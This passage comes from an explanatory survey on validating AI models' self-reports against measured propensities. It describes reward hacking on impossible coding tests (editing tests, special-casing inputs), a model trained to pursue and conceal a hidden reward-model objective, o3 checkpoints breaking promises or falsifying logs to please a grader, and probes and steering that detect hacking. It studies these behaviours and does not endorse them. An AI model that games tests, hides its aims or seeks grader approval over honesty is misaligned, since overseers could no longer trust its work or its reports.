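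A further experiment supports part of the objection. For the essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi made the same trained model give its recommendation immediately, with no reasoning. It followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. A model that ignored nationality would score about 50%, so this one can apply the rule without writing out any reasoning. The essay concludes that the reasoning is mostly a leftover from training, and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. The drop could equally mean that the reasoning helps the model apply the rule. When the reasoning conflicts with what the model would recommend without it, as in the frozen test, the recommendation usually follows the reasoning.

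The self-report "Nationality decides my recommendations" is true on either reading, so scoring it doesn't require choosing between them. "I decide first and justify afterwards" also claims an order of events inside the model, which neither experiment establishes.

### Environments where only the unwanted behaviour succeeds

Loan decisions are easy to score because the unwanted behaviour is visible in the output. On a normal coding task, a program that passes the tests may solve the problem honestly or may exploit the tests, and someone has to read the code to find out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tasks so that the score alone shows which it did.

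ImpossibleBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two existing collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). A "one-off" alteration changes the expected result of a single test. For example, if a function should recognise prime numbers, the altered test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it, so that the same input must give both 4 and 5. The model receives instructions to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. A program that follows the specification will fail the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

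This depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass honestly. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the known correct repair and against an empty one, and discarded any test that either one passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. Some faulty tests probably remain, and an honest solution that passed one of them would be counted as cheating.

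A pass also does not show how the model cheated. The models in the study edited the test files, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls so that the same input could give different results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests. If such a model reported "I special-case the tests", the report would be mostly wrong even if the model cheated often. To check that report, researchers have to sort the passes by method, as Zhong and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.

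The rate also excludes failed attempts. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but a model can't write a special case for a test it can't see. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would have cheated given the chance.

The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, although the wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original tasks. When models could flag a faulty task and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Whether the self-report "I cheat when the tests are impossible" is true of GPT-5 therefore depends on a few sentences in the prompt.

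Finally, an impossible task measures what a model does when honest work cannot succeed. A model might cheat on most impossible tasks but never on a task it can solve, so the benchmark provides good ground truth only for self-reports about impossible tasks.

### Telling a narrow habit from a broader aim

A model may learn a list of separate habits or one aim that produces the same behaviour. The training situations can't distinguish the two, just as they couldn't show what the CoinRun agent had learned before researchers moved the coin. Researchers need a situation that training never rewarded, in which the habits and the aim would lead to different behaviour.

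Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a test at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which are trained to imitate human judgements and supply the reward in RL. One such error was scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 errors, then used supervised finetuning and RL to teach it to exploit 47 of them. They held the other five out of this second stage by removing finetuning examples where those errors could apply and ensuring that exploiting them did not affect the RL reward.

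The two possible self-reports would be "I put chocolate in recipes", along with 46 similar habits, and "I do whatever I believe reward models score highly". Only the second predicts that the model will also exploit the five held-out errors. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end by discussing the poem itself. For each error, an automated classifier looked at answers to ordinary chat requests and computed

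exploitation rate = answers where the model applied the bias / answers where it could have applied it

The denominator of a rate matters because a model that receives no requests for poems cannot show a habit about poems. The documents alone left the exploitation rates about the same as in the original model. The rates rose substantially during the finetuning and RL, for both the 47 trained errors and the five held-out ones. Two other splits of the errors gave similar results.

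Five errors is a small sample, and they come from the same invented set as the trained ones, so a second test used errors that had not appeared in training at all. The model received several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a preference for needless code blocks. The model then answered a question about a different article, and Marks and colleagues counted how often the answer followed the new preference.

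A model might do this only because it copies any preference it has just read about. To control for this, the researchers attributed preferences to four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers, and subtracted the average rate for those groups from the rate for reward models. The difference was near zero before the finetuning and rose during it. General suggestibility would have raised both rates, but the rise was specific to reward models.

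The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim, which earlier versions had sometimes admitted when asked. The final model is therefore a useful test case for self-reports, because its behaviour establishes the broad aim independently of those reports.

### Finding informative edits automatically

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to change because they had planted or suspected it. When a habit is unplanned, researchers first have to guess what triggers it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this guessing in *Would this change your answer?* with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

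CHIVE runs the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It then proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the behaviour's rate changes. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation. One investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

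In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a random-number function. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returned values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or otherwise misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

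Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count a claim that an edit changes the behaviour as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. Discarding them is sensible because, with 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points, so a moderate change would often get the wrong label.

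Smaller samples make this harder. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applied CHIVE to Qwen3.6-27B with 10 responses per prompt, and part of its data consists of edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 10. With 10 responses, a change of at most 10 points is a difference of at most one response. An edit that really raised the rate from 35% to 65% would still show a change that small about a fifth of the time.

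CHIVE mostly finds causes of particular responses, such as two parameter names in one script. Some findings are closer to a propensity. For example, one model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, and in further experiments it did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Neither kind of finding shows whether RL produced the behaviour.

### Impure edits, unnatural inputs and recognised tests

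Changing only one thing in a text is hard. A new first name can suggest a different gender, ethnicity and age at once. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways in job applications, including pronouns, first names and explicit labels. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured female candidates in every version, but the margin ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points, so the effect of gender has no single size. ImpossibleBench's instructions have the same problem. The strict wording that nearly ended GPT-5's cheating told the model to examine the tests, stop, explain the fault and not shape its code to the tests. The experiment doesn't show which of these instructions reduced the cheating.

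Both Arcuschin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues use language models to screen out edits that change more than the intended feature. The CHIVE researchers also filter out behaviour that changes after a trivial rewording, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah. The screening model can still miss problems. Some of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications, for example, combined details that rarely occur together, like a Hispanic-sounding name and a Hindu affiliation.

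Odd combinations matter because a model may react to the oddness itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by editing a model's reasoning in scenarios where the model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had almost no effect, and the model often ignored them or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. An unnatural edit can therefore make a real cause look unimportant. The frozen-reasoning test has a related weakness because it pairs an American applicant with reasoning that the model wrote for a Canadian, a combination it would rarely produce.

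A model that recognises tests poses a different difficulty, because both copies in a matched pair may look like tests. Researchers can delete an explicit cue. In the reward-hacking study of gpt-oss-20b, one training run produced a model that gave harmful answers almost only when the user claimed to be one of its graders, and deleting the paragraph that made this claim gave a clean comparison. But recognition may instead depend on many small details, such as tidy files or two tests that contradict each other, and may leave no trace in the model's reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual. To remove it, researchers would have to make the situation look real without changing the task, and they usually do not know which details the model recognised.

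## Changing what the model believes is rewarded

Some self-reports give a motive, such as a coding model's statement "I do what the grader wants". Researchers can't check this by counting how often the model behaves in certain ways. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that pursues the grader's approval will write the same code as a model that tries to serve its users. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards while keeping the task the same.

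*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to do this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score outputs in training or in a test, or monitor a model already in use. Reward-seeking is a motive, so it can be present without reward hacking, which is a behaviour, and absent when reward hacking occurs. For example, a model may skip difficult tests purely out of habit, just as the CoinRun agent ran right, while a reward-seeker may write honest code for as long as it believes that honest code scores best.

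### Why a claim in the prompt is weak evidence

The easiest way to change what the model believes is rewarded is to state the new claim in the prompt, for example that the grader prefers single quotes and the user prefers double quotes. The model may not believe it, since company leaders and graders seldom care about quotation marks. It may also take the statement as a test, which makes its choice ambiguous. A reward-seeker that suspects a test of loyalty may side with the user because it expects the real grader to reward that, and a model that is loyal to the user would make the same choice.

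Højmark and colleagues tried this method on an early and a late checkpoint from an RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They added a note about conflicting preferences to short Python tasks, then swapped the preferences and measured how far the coding style followed the grader. They told the models to think about the preferences, because otherwise the models often ignored the note.

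Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader in every condition, but the results didn't show which leaned further. With the note in the user's message, the early checkpoint shifted 56 percentage points towards the grader and the late one 69 when the rival was the user, compared with 50 and 48 when the rival was OpenAI's leadership. With the note in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint shifted more. For GPT-5.5, a later model that had undergone safety training, adding one line that labelled the task "subtle_bug" changed the shifts from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5.

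The late checkpoint also reasons more about how others might be testing it. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The late checkpoint also follows instructions less well in general, which would make it respond less to the note whatever its motive.

The researchers also fault the prompt method for not showing the increase in reward-seeking they expected from RL. This is a weaker reason to distrust the method than the reversal in GPT-5.5, because whether RL increases reward-seeking is what needs to be measured.

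### Training two copies on opposite claims

The alternative is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on invented documents so that it treats the claim as true. Marks and colleagues did this with claims about errors in reward models. Højmark and colleagues' version, Contrastive SDF, trains two copies of one model on opposite claims.

The researchers first choose two mutually exclusive coding styles, such as building a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or with an explicit loop. They also contrast single quotes with double quotes, and code that catches errors with code that stops at them. None of these choices affects whether the program is correct.

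They then choose two authorities. In the comparisons that measure reward-seeking, one is always an OpenAI grader, and the other is the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They include the EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a coding model.

For each combination of authority and preferred style, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, an executive says that double quotes are a commitment to users. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If they also described AI models following those preferences, the finetuned model might simply imitate those models.

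One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the rival prefers loops. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers match the amount of text about each authority, then give both copies the same coding tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt. In the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result for a style *f* as

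grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the rival opposes it − rate of *f* when the grader opposes *f* and the rival prefers it

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The grader gap is then 50 points, so the model follows the grader more than the rival. A negative gap would mean it follows the rival more.

The paper often reports the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example, this gap is about 2.2. A change from 1% to 9% is 8 percentage points, but about 2.3 in log-odds. This scale is useful when a style is so rare or so common that its rate can't move far in one direction.

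### Why there has to be a rival

Højmark and colleagues first tried instilling a single belief. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be seeking reward. But it may instead have inferred that users also want comprehensions, which the researchers call belief transfer, or the documents may just have made comprehensions come to mind more easily.

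The researchers did observe belief transfer. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents about an EU law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. In these early experiments, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not use the change to identify which authority the model was trying to please.

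When the documents say that the user wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, the model can't satisfy both. The effect of a style's salience should also largely cancel out between the two copies of the model, because both read about both styles.

However, reversing the documents changes two beliefs at once. Suppose the grader's preference moves the rate by *g* points and the rival's moves it by *u* points. If the effects add, the grader gap is *g* − *u*, so a gap of 50 could come from *g* = 70 and *u* = 20. The gap therefore measures the grader's influence relative to a particular rival. A large positive gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader matter, unless the model is deliberately acting against the rival. A gap of zero is poor evidence that they don't, because the model could be ignoring both authorities or giving them equal weight.

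### Coding style during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style pairs, six pairings of the four authorities and two directions. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks, collecting about 300 answers per set. Ten of the sets included a moral conflict, such as pressure to falsify a compliance report, but for this measurement they looked only at the style of the code.

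Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three rivals. The reported probability of an increase was 1.000 in each case, to three decimal places. The gaps in the three pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, with probabilities of 0.623, 0.980 and 0.835. If the late checkpoint had become more responsive to any authority in the documents, the gaps without the grader could have stayed small because the two effects would offset each other, but this would not by itself explain the grader's lead over the others.

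This finding is an average over tasks, and the increase varied among them. It was clear against every rival on the short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap against the user had grown was only 0.171. On a set of longer programming exercises, the probabilities that the gaps against the three rivals had grown ranged from 0.598 to 0.806.

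These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between finetuning runs, since each rate comes from one finetuned copy. In a check on gpt-oss-20b with an earlier recipe, five repeated runs gave final rates between 82% and 86%. Those runs shared over 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. With only one o3 run and no control run, the results also can't show that the reward caused the increase.

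The late checkpoint also mentions the planted preferences in its reasoning more often, which could widen the gap without any change in motive. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew against all three rivals. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten sets with moral conflicts. Those answers may be unusual, so the check only partly addresses the concern.

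### Promises and falsified reports

To test whether a model's honesty also depends on its beliefs about the grader, Højmark and colleagues replaced the coding styles with a choice between completing a task and being honest. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards task completion above all else and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

In the Broken Promises task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool. It then has to use the tool to finish the work, or keep the promise and fail. The researchers counted how often it broke the promise, using about 300 samples for each rate:

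| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 95% intervals, which account only for sampling error, are roughly 9 to 23 points for the early gap and 73 to 83 points for the late gap, so the increase is far too large to be chance variation in the answers.

Training the late checkpoint on documents that led it to believe the grader rewards completion had little effect on how often it broke its promise. Training it to believe the opposite changed its behaviour much more. One explanation is that RL had already led it to expect a reward for completion. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more salient.

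A second test, Log Falsification, pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to promises. But both tests resemble the situations in the documents, so they don't show that the late checkpoint's honesty in ordinary conversation depends on the grader.

### Testing the measure on models with known dispositions

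Nobody knows in advance how much a checkpoint of o3 seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore built three models from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each meant to please one authority, either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. For each, they prompted the original model to favour that authority, kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to present this preference as its own, and finetuned on the edited runs.

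On the short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. With comprehensions as the style, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points against the user. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader on average, although it had moved towards the user on all four sets compared with the original model. The researchers attribute the remaining lean to the original model's lean towards the grader and to weak training.

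This validation shows that the method can detect a preference for a named authority. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect motives learned in RL, because these models learned from supplied examples whose reasoning openly named the authority. A motive that develops during RL may be less explicit, or may involve a concept of reward that doesn't match the grader in the documents. The researchers acknowledge that their finetuning probably instilled surface patterns more than deep preferences.

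Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to train two further models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to tamper with the tests. On the short Python tasks, with comprehensions as the style, the average grader gap over the three rivals was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

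These results are encouraging, but we know only that these two models hack, not whether they do so to please a grader, which is what the method is supposed to determine. A model could learn to edit tests by habit, in which case finding no increase in the gap would not prove the method wrong. There was also no comparison with models given the same coding RL without a reward for cheating, and the o3 results suggest that ordinary capabilities training may increase the gap too.

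### What a gap of 33 points means

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with RL before releasing it, so its 33-point gap may reflect real reward-seeking. The gap may also come from the documents. Claims that a code grader checks coding style are easier to believe than claims that a company's leaders care about it, and graders are more closely related to programming than EU law is. OpenAI's models also learn to rank instructions from different sources, and some of the researchers' earlier test models gave an OpenAI grader extra weight for that reason.

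Kimi K2.5's gap is 2 points, so the same documents don't push every model towards the grader. But Kimi K2.5 has less reason to treat an OpenAI grader as its own, so the comparison can't settle what the 33 points mean. The researchers propose replacing the rival with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding as a grader is, but they haven't run that test.

Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain changes from one checkpoint to another, since every checkpoint trains on the same documents. This holds only if those differences affect every checkpoint in the same way. The claims about leadership might be less convincing to a later checkpoint, for example. On a 20-point scale of realism, the late o3 checkpoint rated the documents about 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the early one did, with a drop for every authority. They consider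 this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it can see may differ from what it absorbs by training on it.

### Whether both beliefs took hold

The comparison is fair only if the model learned both preferences. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly and the rivals' at high rates, but their reasoning while coding almost never mentioned the rivals. So when an answer follows the grader, the model may have thought only of the grader's preference rather than chosen between the two.

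The leadership-pleasing model had a more serious imbalance. After training on documents about EU law and OpenAI's leadership, it recalled the leadership's preference almost every time but the EU law's only 27% of the time. Training on the EU documents alone raised that recall to 100%, so the model was able to learn them. In 18% of the 312 EU-law answers examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences but answered to please the leadership. In another 33%, it attributed the wrong preference to the law.

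Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had the belief but its loyalty interfered with recall. This fits the 18% well. The 33% look more like confusion, and a model that is confused about the law can't knowingly side against it. The distinction may not matter for predicting behaviour, but "I prefer the leadership to the law" is a claim about motive, and poor recall weakens the evidence for it.

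Correct recall also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on a belief, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) argues that beliefs instilled by documents can be shallow. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model doubted the planted claims and found one, but the search could detect only written doubts. In the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the forum version of the paper, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models.

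### Scoring a report about motive

For a given task and rival, researchers can use this method to measure the answer to "Would you act differently if the grader wanted something else?" If the late o3 checkpoint answered no about breaking promises in the coding task, the answer would be false. A flat no from the early checkpoint would also be false, because its gap is 16 points, but "somewhat" would be fair. To score the claim "I care more about the grader than the user", researchers would need to measure the gap with the user as the rival.

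A denial from a model with a gap near zero is harder to score, because the grader and the rival may have equal influence or the planted beliefs may not have surfaced during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the recipe doesn't suit that model.

Researchers should question the original checkpoint, because the finetuned copies hold planted beliefs. They then have to assume that the document training changed little else, but it did change some things. The three authority-pleasing models chose their authority's option in 67% to 72% of held-out scenarios before the document training and in only 37% to 46% afterwards, although that authority was still the clear favourite. After the document training, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited test files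 in just 2% of runs, no more often than the unmodified model given the same training. It still passed impossible tests more often than that model did, at 39% against 16%.

The gap also can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It could be the same for a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid further training. Checking a self-report such as "I want reward" or "I want to avoid being changed" would therefore require other evidence.

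Before the document training, Højmark and colleagues asked the three authority-pleasing models what they optimised for, but they did not score self-reports against the grader gap. The grader-pleasing model named the grader in 99% of its answers, the user-pleasing model named users in 82%, and the leadership-pleasing model named the leadership in 94%. These percentages are higher than the 67% to 72% measured in behaviour, but that doesn't show that the models overclaimed. The researchers asked for a top priority, and a model can name its top priority every time while acting on it only 70% of the time. The models had also trained on reasoning that stated this priority outright, so they may have been repeating what they had learned to write.

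## Reading a propensity from internal activations

Nearly all the measurements so far come from what models write. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and look for a pattern that accompanies the behaviour. This could help when the outputs are ambiguous, such as when a model never mentions a grader that influences its work. But the pattern needs checking too, and most of the checks rely on behaviour.

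### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a vector of activations, typically thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, researchers first choose a layer and which tokens to read, such as the last token of the prompt or an average over the answer's tokens. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same whatever answer the model then writes, so a probe there can at best estimate how likely a hack is on that task. A probe on the answer's tokens can tell one answer from another, but it may only be responding to the text of a hack that the model has already written.

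A linear probe multiplies each number *h* in the vector by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

Researchers need labelled examples to choose the weights. They can run the model on many tasks and have a grader label each answer 1 for a hack or 0 for honest work. They then fit the weights so that *p* is high for hacks and low for honest work, leaving the language model unchanged. For a new answer, the probe outputs a value of *p*, such as 0.9, and the average over many answers estimates the hack rate.

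The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can also find a direction without labelling any of the model's behaviour. They write pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, record the activations for each sentence, and average the differences.

### What 84% accuracy can mean

Suppose a coding model hacks in 160 of 1,000 answers, and a probe classifies 84% of the answers correctly. A base-rate predictor, which here labels every answer "no hack", also scores 84%. The probe may be just as useless, or it may have detected 80 of the 160 hacks and wrongly flagged 80 of the 840 honest answers, which also makes 840 correct classifications.

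Balanced accuracy separates these cases. It averages the share of hacks the probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest, which gives 50% for the base-rate predictor and about 70% for the probe that caught 80 hacks. Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 50% for guessing.

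An accuracy of 84% can mislead even when half the answers are hacks. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 20 tasks, with 50 answers each. The model hacks 84% of the time on ten of the tasks and 16% of the time on the other ten. A probe that only identifies the task and predicts its usual outcome will be right 84% of the time, as long as the test answers come from the same 20 tasks. Such a probe gives the researchers no information beyond the number of hacks they had already counted for each task.

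Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced a check for this kind of memorization while studying how language models represent grammar. Their control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

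Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes were more selective on this task than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep a probe simple.

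In the 20-task example, a suitable control would shuffle the labels among the answers to each task and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. A probe that only recognises the task would score about 84% on both sets of labels, so its selectivity would be zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes on a model's written reasoning, where position in the reasoning could reveal the label. The real probes outperformed probes trained on labels shuffled within each position by an average of 28.4 AUC points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

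Low selectivity leaves open whether the activations encode the property, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it the same way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned little, so the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe.

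Testing on new tasks is a more direct check, because a probe that had memorized the 20 tasks could fall to 50% on others. To compare a propensity before and after RL, researchers also need to test the probe on a checkpoint it was not trained on. RL may shift all the activations a little, so the same cutoff flags more answers even though the model hacks no more often.

### A direction that tracked hacking during RL

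Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested a direction on reward hacking that models learned in RL. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. They chose these small models because they came from the last generation before RL with automatically checked answers became a standard part of training, so earlier RL of this kind could not account for the hacking.

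In one condition, but not in the control, the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Wu and Tang then gave all the trained models write access and measured how often they hacked. Phi-4-mini did so 99.9% of the time after training with access and 2.5% after training without it. For Llama, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%. The self-report "RL taught me to rewrite the tests" would be only partly right, because both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps. At first their replacement tests contained checks that their own code failed, but later they replaced the checks with print statements, which always passed.

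To find a "shortcut" direction, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. They computed the direction from 60 pairs and tested it on the other 20, where the shortcut sentence scored higher every time. A direction with a true accuracy of about 86% could still get all 20 right, and these pairs resemble the first 60, so code was a much harder test. On code, the direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 97.0%, compared with 51% to 57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. During training, the average shortcut score rose with the hack rate when the models had write access and stayed flat when they did not.

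Wu and Tang also recomputed the direction in the checkpoints after RL, using the same sentences. Its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The hacking and non-hacking checkpoints therefore share the direction, so its presence can't show whether a model has the propensity. They differ in how strongly the direction is active while the model works on code.

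Only the hacking answers contain a rewritten test function, so the direction may partly reflect the presence of that text. The controls for verbosity and style do not rule this out. A better control would be answers that contain similar test code because the user asked for it.

### Independence and use

A probe trained on behavioural labels can't confirm those labels. If a grader mistakes every program that prints something for a hack, the probe will learn to flag printing. It will score well on new answers labelled by the same grader, since those labels contain the same mistake. Wu and Tang's direction depends less on such labels because it came from unrelated sentences, but they still used labelled answers to decide that "shortcut" tracked hacking better than their directions for deception and evaluation awareness.

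Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. The loan-approval model in Arditi and colleagues' experiment read each applicant's nationality both before and after RL, so a probe could probably recover it from either checkpoint. But RL caused the model to base its decisions on nationality, and the probe would not reveal that change.

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers alter the activations while the model writes, which is known as steering, and measure the behaviour again. If *v* is a vector of length 1 along the direction, they can do either of the following:

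adding the direction: *h* becomes *h* + *αv*

removing the direction: *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *α* sets the strength, and *h* · *v* measures how far the activations already lie along the direction. If adding the direction raises the hack rate, the direction can cause hacking, but the trained model may hack through a different mechanism. If removing it lowers the hack rate, the model may rely on it, or the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it can't write any working code. Researchers therefore need to check output quality and repeat the test with an unrelated direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pairs its interventions with random ones of matched size for this reason.

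If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may still need the information, because other directions may carry it too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information is still available.

Wu and Tang blocked the shortcut direction while the models generated answers during RL. Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 72.3% with the block and 99.9% without it, and Llama's was 53.4% with the block and 78.9% without it. Blocking the direction seems to have reduced hacking, but most of it remained. Wu and Tang suggest that the models' weights adapted to bypass the block. To measure how much a finished model relies on the direction, researchers would have to remove it after training and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated direction.

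Wu and Tang had more success with a penalty that reduced the reward for answers with high shortcut scores. The best version lowered the hack rates to 24.9% and 15.1%. According to the paper, the shortcut scores came from the last token of the prompt, where all answers to the same prompt have identical activations, so the description is probably incomplete. Training against a probe also weakens it as a measurement, because a low score may then mean the model hacks in a way the probe misses. Wu and Tang could still evaluate the result because they counted hacks separately.

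### One vector behind a habit and its report

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* shows that a habit and a model's report of it can be closely linked. The researchers finetuned models on tasks from *Tell Me About Yourself*, including risky choices and the codeword game, and on examples of insecure code. They used a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, which can shift that layer's output only along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. They then replaced the adapter with a constant vector added to the activations. They had fitted this vector to make the training set's desired answers more likely.

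The scores give the share of answers that a classifier judged self-aware, meaning that the model described the trained behaviour when asked about itself:

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Codeword "ring" | Codeword "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Single fitted vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

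A vector fitted to the trained behaviour also produced the matching self-report, so steering along a single direction could cause both. But the scores cover only questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", so they do not show how insecure the steered model's code was. If the same direction drives both the behaviour and the self-report, a probe along that direction will tend to agree with the self-report, and this agreement adds little evidence.

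The study found no general direction for self-awareness. Vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced a self-aware answer only 10% to 22% of the time. All these models learned from supplied examples, so it is still unknown whether habits learned in RL are equally compact.

### Comparing features before and after training

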